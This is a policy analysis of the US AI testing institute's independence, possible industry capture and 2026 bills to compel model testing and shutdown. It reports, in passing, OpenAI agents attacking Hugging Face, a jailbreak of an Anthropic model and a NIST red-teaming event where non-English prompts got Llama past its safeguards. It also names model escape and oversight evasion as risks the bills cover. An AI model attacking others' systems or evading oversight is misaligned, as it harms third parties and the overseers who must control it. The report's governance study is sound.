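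Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that single enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody has debated. The R Street Institute went further, saying the controls amounted to the mandatory preclearance that Trump's own June order had disclaimed. That criticism is fair politically but weaker legally, because the order did not change the export laws.

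The government acted quickly partly because it skipped the steps that would have shown whether the jailbreak was serious. Emergency powers are often used this way, and 18 days is not long for a review involving two technical agencies. The speed also depended on luck, because Jassy happened to have a call with the White House that Thursday. If Amazon had told only Anthropic, officials might have heard about the jailbreak much later or not at all. There is no sign that the institute's own tests prompted any of the government's actions.

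To act as quickly next time with fewer doubts about the result, officials would need to know in advance which findings justify stopping a release and whose tests count. The unpublished August framework may settle both questions, but developers who were not briefed still cannot tell what kind of jailbreak could get their product pulled from the market.

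## Independence from the White House and from industry

Both sides in the dispute over Fable cited the institute's unpublished findings, so outsiders had to decide whom to believe. That decision depends partly on whether the White House or a developer could have influenced what the institute found or what it was free to tell people.

### What independence means

A testing body needs three kinds of independence. Its testers must be free to choose their methods and report the results they get, no matter who objects. It must be free to make those results public. Its leadership and funding must also be secure, so that nobody can punish an unwelcome result by dismissing the director or cutting the budget.

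A body can have one kind of independence without the others. Scientists in a weapons laboratory may report honestly to their superiors for decades without publishing anything. An office whose director can easily be fired may be free to publish, but its staff may still learn to avoid awkward questions. This pressure is hard to detect because nobody has to give an order.

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees parts of American finance. Such a body might be independent of the White House, but not obviously of the developers.

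The institute belongs to the executive branch, so complete independence from the President isn't realistic and may not be desirable. An elected president can reasonably tell it to study hacking before discrimination, but not what to conclude about how good a model is at hacking.

### Two directors in four months

White House control over the institute tightened during 2026, but the evidence for some of the steps is much better than for others.

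| Date in 2026 | Event | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns leaves after four days as director | Several news reports agree that the White House forced him out; unnamed officials supply the motive |
| May | The announcement of three new testing agreements disappears from the web | Its absence from NIST's list of news; unnamed people say the White House ordered it |
| By 9 June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
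| 20 July | The Commerce Department confirms that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, has resigned | An official statement, with no reason given |
| By 8 November | Staff report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Burns was an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House abruptly asked him to resign, and some officials blamed its feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June Wall Street Journal article. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* says The Washington Post reported in April that the White House acted after realising that he had worked at Anthropic.

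Officials' objection to Burns is easier to explain as an objection to Anthropic, his former employer, than as a general concern about conflicts of interest. Such a concern would be reasonable, since he would have supervised tests of Anthropic and its rivals. But a general rule against such ties would also have excluded the institute's Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI, though officials may have wanted a stricter standard for the director than for his technical staff.

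His successor, Fall, had no such history. He trained as a neuroscientist and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, about three months after his appointment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed the next day that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which made AI safety front-page news just after the institute had lost its director.

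Nobody in the administration has said why Fall left. Some critics treat his departure as a second dismissal, but there is little public evidence for that. He may have been frustrated that the White House had made its main decisions about Anthropic's models without the institute, or he may have had private reasons.

Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Arvind Raman has been acting director since. Reports in July suggested the administration would nominate a permanent director within several weeks, but it had not filled the post by 8 November. Raman also runs NIST full-time, and his staff can't know how long his decisions will stand. A temporary director would also find it hard to resist an instruction from the White House.

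The institute's regular budget has not grown with its duties, but this looks more like neglect than a threat. There is no sign that anyone has cut the budget to punish a finding.

### The halt to publication

The instruction to stop publishing came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. Hindustan Times reports that the instruction was to apply while the administration implemented the executive order of 2 June, and that CAISI continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was "working closely together".

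People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, a motive that had little to do with hiding bad news. These officials also thought the June order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Other decisions that summer fit this account. A White House memo on national security, published in early June, discussed AI threats without mentioning CAISI. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV.

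The same unnamed people said that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until the order was finished. An early-June copy of NIST's list of the institute's news includes the DeepSeek evaluation published that May but not the agreements. On 5 June, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) still described the agreements, and there is no sign that the companies or CAISI cancelled them.

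The halt was also incomplete. CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but gives its developer's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI probably released it at least five weeks after the instruction. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on 23 July. In October the office put its newest name on the guidance about agent incidents. The Associated Press wrote in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. That was too sweeping for the whole period since June, although no assessment of a particular model seems to have appeared after July.

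CAISI had already stopped publishing full evaluations of American models, so the June instruction mainly put its reports on Chinese models at risk. This is another reason the public lost less information than the headlines suggested.

However, the two July reports were narrower than CAISI's 2025 reports on Chinese models, because neither covers censorship. There is an innocent explanation for the Kimi K3 report, since UK AISI and CAISI said that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few cyber tests. That explanation doesn't apply to GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on its own rented servers.

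### What Congress asked

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the most direct questions. In a letter on 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of documents about the testing agreements and the block on reports. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna wrote on the first page that Fall had "resigned", but in his questions he wrote that the White House had "ousted"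 Fall.

Khanna wanted a reply by 1 September. It is unclear whether Lutnick sent one. The Associated Press reported in November that Congress had been asking about the reports, but did not mention any answer. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the office.

Ten days before Khanna wrote, five Senate Democrats had asked senior officials how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the nonprofit reached an agreement with the administration in September, but that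 Cairncross's office still refused to hand over key documents.

Budd and Khanna both relied heavily on competition with China. That is politically shrewd, but support for the institute's right to publish is therefore strongest when its findings embarrass a Chinese company. A demand for a critical report on an American model would be a harder test of that support.

### A study NIST never released

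NIST had already left at least one inconvenient study unpublished. The study was a red-teaming exercise that NIST ran in October 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems, at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as getting them to leak private data or produce false information, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). They tested Meta's Llama model, a platform for building AI models, a security product and a generator of video avatars. Representatives of all four developers took part.

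One participant said requests in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu were especially effective at getting past Llama's safeguards. In some cases the model gave instructions for joining extremist groups.

The teams also tested NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI. They found some parts more useful than others, and some risk categories too vague to apply. This was probably the most valuable result, because companies were using the guidance to check their products and nobody told them which parts didn't work. The developers who attended could at least fix the problems they had seen.

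NIST finished the report near the end of the Biden administration. MPost describes it as one of several NIST documents that stayed unpublished because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. Participants, some of them anonymous, guessed at different reasons. One suspected a retreat from anything that looked like diversity work, and others pointed to a new focus on weapons and closer ties with technology companies.

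If the guess about diversity is right, NIST may have held the report back before Trump's officials asked for anything. Self-censorship of this kind leaves no instruction for a journalist or a senator to find. But the evidence is second-hand and doesn't establish who made the decision or when. The method can't have been the problem, since Trump's AI Action Plan proposed a similar government hackathon in July 2025.

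The Action Plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. This could limit what testers find without anyone suppressing a result, because a tester who follows the revised framework will have less reason to check whether a model spreads falsehoods.

### The line to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, which the article doesn't identify. Its sources were two former officials who knew of the continuing discussions and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals.

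The informality is itself a problem because it can hide who was responsible for a decision, which a formal chain of command would at least show. Suppose the testers draft a finding that a popular American model gives useful help with a pathogen, and a White House aide calls to suggest another two weeks of tests. The suggestion could be good science or a way to protect a product launch. If the aide's office has no official role, there may be no record of the call and nobody who has to explain it.

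Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could serve the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, worried that officials were treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

These fears are about what could happen, and there is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a test score or told the institute what to conclude. The record on publication and leadership is worse. That makes the lack of evidence about findings less reassuring, because outsiders would usually discover a distorted finding by reading it once it is published.

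### When secrecy and closeness help

Some findings are dangerous to publish. If testers discover a sentence that switches off a model's refusals, publishing it immediately would help criminals until the developer fixed the fault. Security researchers commonly tell the company about such a fault first and publish after it is fixed. Instructions for making a pathogen would have to stay secret permanently. Budd accepted the need for some secrecy, and noted that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers.

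The danger of publishing is a weaker reason to withhold scores and general conclusions. In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 failed to refuse exploit work, even though nobody could recall that model. If officials thought that report was safe to release, danger alone can't explain their silence about American models, which the developers can still fix. Developers already advertise their models' strengths, so scores would probably add little to what a foreign spy knows about which American model is most worth stealing. Trade secrets and the terms of the testing agreements are more likely reasons for the silence.

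The case for closeness to the President is better. The Associated Press noted an argument that it could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. The events of June 2026 support this case, since the people who decided what happened to Fable had influence with Trump and the institute didn't. A scientist among them might have told them that weaker models could also do what had alarmed them.

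The British example is somewhat encouraging, because UK AISI has access to the head of government and still publishes research. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer.

But Leung's two roles are public, while the American arrangement is informal and began after the institute stopped publishing and lost two directors. The promised benefits had not arrived by 8 November. If the White House gave the institute more money and a permanent head and let it publish, the case for closeness would be fairly strong.

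### The capture argument

Capture happens when a public body comes to favor the interests of the industry it deals with over those of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture does not require bribery, because officials who spend all day with an industry's engineers can come to share their view of what is reasonable.

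The argument that the institute is open to capture has four premises:

1. It needs developers' consent to test American models before release.
2. It needs people and knowledge that are mostly found inside those companies.
3. Its mandate ties it to the industry's success.
4. Company leaders advise the officials above it.

Therefore, the institute will tend to go easy on the developers.

The institute needs developers' consent to test their models, so its testers have a reason to avoid offending them. Developers have less to fear from a dispute, though they would lose access to the institute's knowledge of weapons and hacking.

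The premise about people and knowledge is also largely true. Christiano and Burns came from developers, and many of the experts Michael Kratsios hopes to recruit for short periods would presumably return to industry. A tester who hopes to work for a developer in 2028 has a motive to test it leniently in 2027, even if she never acts on that motive. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised in the settlement over Fable may make testing more efficient, but such help gives a company some control over how thorough the testing is.

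The mandate is the best documentary evidence for the argument. The Department of Commerce made the institute "industry's primary point of contact" in 2025, and kept that phrase after the latest renaming. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list did not include warning Americans about American models, although testers can do some of that under secure deployment.

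An office that promotes a product has a conflict of interest if it finds that the product is dangerous. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 after critics complained that an agency promoting nuclear power could not regulate it strictly. The institute has no regulatory powers, but the conflict could still affect what it chooses to test. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department because the department's main purpose is economic growth.

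The leaders of Meta and Nvidia and a founder of Google have had seats on the President's technology council. They don't supervise the institute, so their seats are better evidence of industry influence on the White House than on the institute's testers. Influence on the White House may matter more, because a developer has little need to influence a small laboratory if it can persuade the officials who decide what the laboratory may publish.

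Together, the premises show that there is motive and opportunity for capture, but not that it has happened. There seems to be no published study of whether developers have changed the institute's findings.

### Scarce experts and friendly lobbyists

One reply is that almost everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a company that builds them, or would like to. A rule against hiring such people would protect the institute from their loyalties but make it much worse at finding flaws. Fall's appointment shows that the White House could find a director from government science, but a director doesn't have to build the tests. The institute should probably hire experts from industry and keep each of them away from tests of a former employer's models. Even that would be difficult with a few dozen staff and five large developers.

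Another reply is that companies would want a captured body to stay weak, whereas OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISI. In June 2026 it published a policy blueprint calling for more resources and responsibilities for CAISI, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the office's sophisticated testing, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI also discussed with officials how to preserve CAISI's power.

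This shows that at least one developer did not want the institute to disappear, but it is weak evidence about capture. Stigler argued that established companies can benefit from regulation, especially if it burdens their smaller rivals. A long government test would burden OpenAI less than a start-up. OpenAI also faced a choice of testers. Analysts told the newspaper that companies might worry about national security officials slowing their releases, so OpenAI may have preferred the examiner it already knew.

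David Sacks made a similar accusation in July, when officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. He called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" trying to get rid of open-source competition, Straight Arrow News reported. Sacks, a venture capitalist, is hardly neutral. He had also warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever did it. The quarrel still shows that "industry" has no single interest for the institute to serve.

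The events of June count against the simplest version of the capture argument. OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its role, but Cairncross restricted it. Any influence OpenAI had over the testers was not enough to protect them from the White House.

### How to tell capture from cooperation

Much of the evidence people cite for industry capture would look the same if the institute were doing its job well. A good tester also meets developers often, hires their former engineers and tells them about flaws in private. Evidence helps distinguish capture from good testing only if it is more likely under one than the other.

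Publication could supply it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary testing office publishes half of its unwelcome findings about American developers and that a captured office publishes one in ten. If there have been five such findings and none has come out, the probability of that silence is

0.5^5 ≈ 3% for the ordinary office, and 0.9^5 ≈ 59% for the captured one.

The silence would be about 19 times as likely from the captured office, so it would be strong evidence of capture. But if the White House forbade both offices to publish anything of the kind, both would certainly be silent, and the silence would not be evidence of capture. Political control over publication therefore also hides any influence that companies have, whether or not anyone intends it to.

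Even under a ban, congressional committees could ask to compare the testers' drafts with the final versions and see who requested the changes. Correcting a technical mistake would be ordinary cooperation, but a pattern of warnings getting softer after developers read them, without new data, would suggest capture by industry.

Comparing CAISI with UK AISI could also help. Developers credited UK AISI, and not CAISI, with finding flaws in their 2026 models. Capture would explain this, but so would CAISI's smaller budget. A smaller budget should make CAISI worse at finding flaws in every country's models. If CAISI matched UK AISI on Chinese models and fell behind only on American ones, its budget would be a poor explanation, although the two bodies would need similar access to the models for the comparison to be fair.

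Harsh findings can also be evidence of independence, depending on which company they concern. CAISI's reported rejection of Anthropic's first repairs to Fable suggests that Anthropic had not captured the institute. But the White House was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time, so the finding did not put CAISI at odds with its superiors. An unwelcome finding about a company that the White House was trying to please would be much better evidence of independence from both the White House and industry.

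## What a law could add

A law could make the institute permanent, give it more money, or give it authority over developers. Congress could do any of these without the others. With a statute and $100 million a year, the institute would be hard to abolish and could run many more tests, but a developer could still refuse to show it a model.

The bills that made the most progress in 2026 would make the office permanent and fund it, but keep cooperation voluntary. Bolder bills followed in the second half of the year, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. By early December, Congress had three proposals to let the government block a dangerous model, but had passed none of them.

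### Permanence and money

In February 2026 four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. MeriTalk reported that the bill would write the institute into law and have NIST develop voluntary standards, security tools and ways to detect AI-generated content. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law, even though it imposed nothing on American developers.

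The House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June. The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the acronym CAISI, and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is twice the regular budget, though Congress would still have to provide the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting a cap on how many top technical experts the office could hire, but withdrew both proposals. House appropriators had set a ceiling of $20 million, Transformer reported.

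Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under this bill CAISI could do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better". That seems right. A statute would stop a Commerce Secretary from closing the office simply by announcing it, and it might reassure scientists who are considering a job there. A president could still force out a director or leave the post empty. The National AI Advisory Committee now gets little attention, even though it has had a statute since 2021. Officials could also keep blocking the institute's reports unless the law required it to publish them.

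The bill also requires a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with classified weapons work, so it would suit the testers best. The War Department knows more about military uses, but Anthropic might hesitate to give its models to the department that labelled it a supply chain risk.

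### Audits without binding advice

Obernolte's larger project was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft he published on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to LawAI, he had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had helped persuade her.

The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the institute for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. The largest developers would face two audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's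 *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

However, the law would require only the audits, and developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The audits would still be useful, because a developer that ignored a written warning would have a hard time defending itself in court if its system later caused harm.

The draft met opposition because it would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that most Democrats found that provision too broad and that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter". Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills for different committees. The House had not voted on any of them by 17 September. That day, Obernolte said he hoped to combine them for a floor vote in December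 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no sign of such a vote so far.

### Bills that would compel developers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025, well before the summer's incidents. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request. Those that did not comply could not release their models and would face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The institute might lose much of its work to the Energy Department. The bill does not seem to have advanced since it was proposed.

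The safety rules from the Great American AI Act became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a system of private auditors could lead to a government order. The bill concerns catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

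A licensed auditor would assess how well a developer manages that risk and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor would have another week to judge whether that was enough. The Commerce Department would get a report within 30 days of the original assessment. If the auditor thought the danger was imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

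The developer could therefore reject an auditor's advice only until the danger became imminent. The power over internal use would also cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which were running inside OpenAI.

The bill has weaknesses. These assessments apply only to companies that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A start-up with a highly capable model but few customers would be exempt, although the Secretary could still suspend its model. Licensed auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct, so their main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence.

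In November Trahan started revising the bill, and Obernolte had not formally joined her by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published that day, compared her version with two new proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also require developers to meet federal safety standards and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release.

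The SAFE AI Act would change the institute the most. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight, which could amount to banning fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. Models have changed so much in the past 18 months that the people writing the standards would have to guess what they were regulating.

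Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a strong power that might not apply to the kind of incident that preceded it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's incident began in a test with an unreleased model.

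All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several of the bills' sponsors will gain influence, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If everyone voted and every Democrat agreed, an override would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill to fund the institute could probably attract that many, but this looks much harder for a licensing bill.

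### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government has already tried once to make AI developers disclose information under existing law. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs and safety tests. The Commerce Department began demanding information in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

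The duty lasted less than 15 months, and because the reports were confidential, outsiders can't tell whether they revealed anything important. But a president can sometimes use an old law to make developers provide information, and his successor can end that requirement on his first day. Congress could make such a duty last by writing it into law.

Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would partly replace the reporting requirements in Biden's order. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, thefts of model weights and attempts by a model to evade oversight, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Commerce Department would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Officials would learn more about failures than under Biden's order, but they would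 get less advance notice of much larger models, because the order also covered training runs in which nothing had gone wrong yet.

### Two bodies abroad

The United Kingdom has gone further than the United States without compelling developers to cooperate. UK AISI is much larger than the US institute but has no more power over developers. It feeds its findings into British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

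The European Union's AI Act sets compulsory rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and, if those don't provide enough information, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

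The strictest European rules generally start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. But the AI Office doesn't license models, so a developer can release one in Europe without approval, then face an investigation. The developer could also choose not to launch in Europe, which would deprive European customers of the model without making anyone else safer.

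The table compares the three existing bodies with what two of the American bills would create. "Without consent" refers to models that the public can't download.

| Body | Test without consent? | Demand documents? | Publish findings? | Delay or stop a release? | Fine a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | No | No | The law allows it; officials restricted it in June 2026 | No | No |
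| UK AISI | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, within confidentiality rules | No approval before release, but it can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, through the Commission |
| Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Through licensed auditors | Yes, including the auditors' evidence | Developers would publish edited audit reports | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Yes, through the courts |
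| Energy Department under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes, including code and weights | Sponsors promise public information | Yes, until the developer complies | Yes |

A "yes" in the table does not mean that officials can enter a data centre and take a model. The AI Office's right to test works only if a developer would rather give access than pay a fine. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. UK AISI's longer record shows that a well-funded office can find serious flaws with developers' consent, but not what developers withheld.

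### State laws

While Congress debated, several states passed their own laws. The Federation of American Scientists lists the laws in California, New York and Connecticut among the reasons that evaluation is becoming a core part of AI governance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. Illinois appears to have gone further in SB 315 by requiring independent audits.

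An audit may check only that a company followed its own safety plan, has the right signatures and stored the weights securely, without testing the model, for instance on questions about pathogens. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass. But an auditor with access to internal records might notice that engineers had ignored a warning, which the institute could easily miss during two weeks with the finished model.

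OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". Developers would have a single set of rules, but Congress might freeze those rules at their 2026 level and prevent states from improving them. Trahan's revised bill would avoid this by overriding only weaker state laws.

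### Assurance and equal treatment

If a law made tests compulsory, developers could no longer withhold a model from the institute, so the absence of a warning would be more informative. A duty to publish would also stop officials from blocking a warning.

A legal requirement can also help companies that want to be careful. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that developers face a collective action problem because a company that puts safety first may fall behind its rivals. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to submit to a thorough test. Each test costs the developer that takes it $50 million in delays, but it also reduces the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and that reduction is worth $40 million to each company. If only one developer tests, it loses another $30 million in sales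 to its rival.

| | B tests | B doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A +30, B +30 | A −40, B +70 |
| A doesn't test | A +70, B −40 | A 0, B 0 |

Each company does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. So both skip it and gain nothing, although each would gain $30 million if both tested. A law requiring both to test would make both better off.

The numbers in the example are invented, and real developers have cooperated more than it predicts. Five large developers have signed agreements with the institute. They may have done so because customers value a tested model, or because the current tests are too short to be much of a burden. If the second explanation is right, cooperation could weaken once tests are thorough enough to delay a launch.

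Some developers have asked for binding rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Dario Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing after Trump's June 2026 order. Their support may be partly self-interested, but it weakens the claim that the industry could not tolerate binding rules.

A law could also make the government treat developers more consistently than the White House did in the summer of 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, so a developer would know what to dispute if it thought officials were wrong. If the Commerce Department had published relevant test methods, the Secretary would have to apply them before making a final finding.

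### Delay, and thinner cooperation

Mandatory testing could delay useful models, including those that help hospitals and banks repair their software. The length of the delay would depend largely on the testers' capacity. If five developers each submitted ten models or major updates a year, and each test occupied a team for three weeks, an institute with two teams could test about 35 of the 50 and would end the year with 15 waiting. A developer that submitted a model at the end of that year would wait about five months for a team. Congress could easily create this backlog by requiring tests without funding the testers.

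Saxena reported that the argument Representative Sam Liccardo hears against safety rules is competition with China. A five-month delay would be serious, since CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was only eight months behind the American frontier. A three-week delay would matter much less, and it would not accumulate from one model to the next, because the developer's engineers could work on the next model during the test. The objection is therefore strong against an underfunded testing law but fairly weak against a well-funded one with a firm deadline for the testers.

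The loss of cooperation is harder to prevent. Engineers who now show the institute unfinished work might stop if a bad result could block their product. Lawyers would advise giving only what the statute required. Congress could keep voluntary research separate from compulsory tests, perhaps with different staff, but a developer might not trust the separation. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, could also limit access. Bullock thinks it poses problems for the section on auditors' access in a draft law from Anthropic.

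### Standards that age badly

A statute is hard to change, and AI developers can make a fixed threshold obsolete by finding more efficient methods. Biden's order, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. If a new method could produce an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing, a model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations last year would need 4 × 10^25 this year and fall outside the rules.

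Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official could raise the threshold by regulation, but the text as introduced does not let the official lower it. This protects small companies from a growing burden, but it also prevents the official from extending the law to smaller models that turn out to have dangerous abilities.

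A threshold based on what a model can do, like the one in the June executive order, would stay useful for longer. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. Congress could use computing power to decide who must contact the institute, and the results of a short test to decide who faces a longer one.

### A veto in the wrong hands

A president with the power to block dangerous models could use it against a harmless model from a company he dislikes. This worry is realistic because the administration had already banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's models and pushed out a CAISI director partly because he had worked for the company. Bullock called emergency shutdown powers one of the easiest provisions to abuse for "a hypothetical President who hypothetically might not like a certain frontier AI company".

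In October, Anthropic was quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The judge could act only against an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The company had good reason to be afraid, but the bill would also override some state laws and rely much less on federal rules than the FRONTIER Act.

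A judge would be a useful check if hearings could take place within hours, as they do for some urgent injunctions. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the Commerce Secretary to consult a new under secretary for AI security. The Secretary could ignore the advice, so technical staff could not prevent a political decision. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for Congress to create an agency that is independent of the President. It proposes a federally supervised clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that neither a company nor a politician could pick a friendly auditor.

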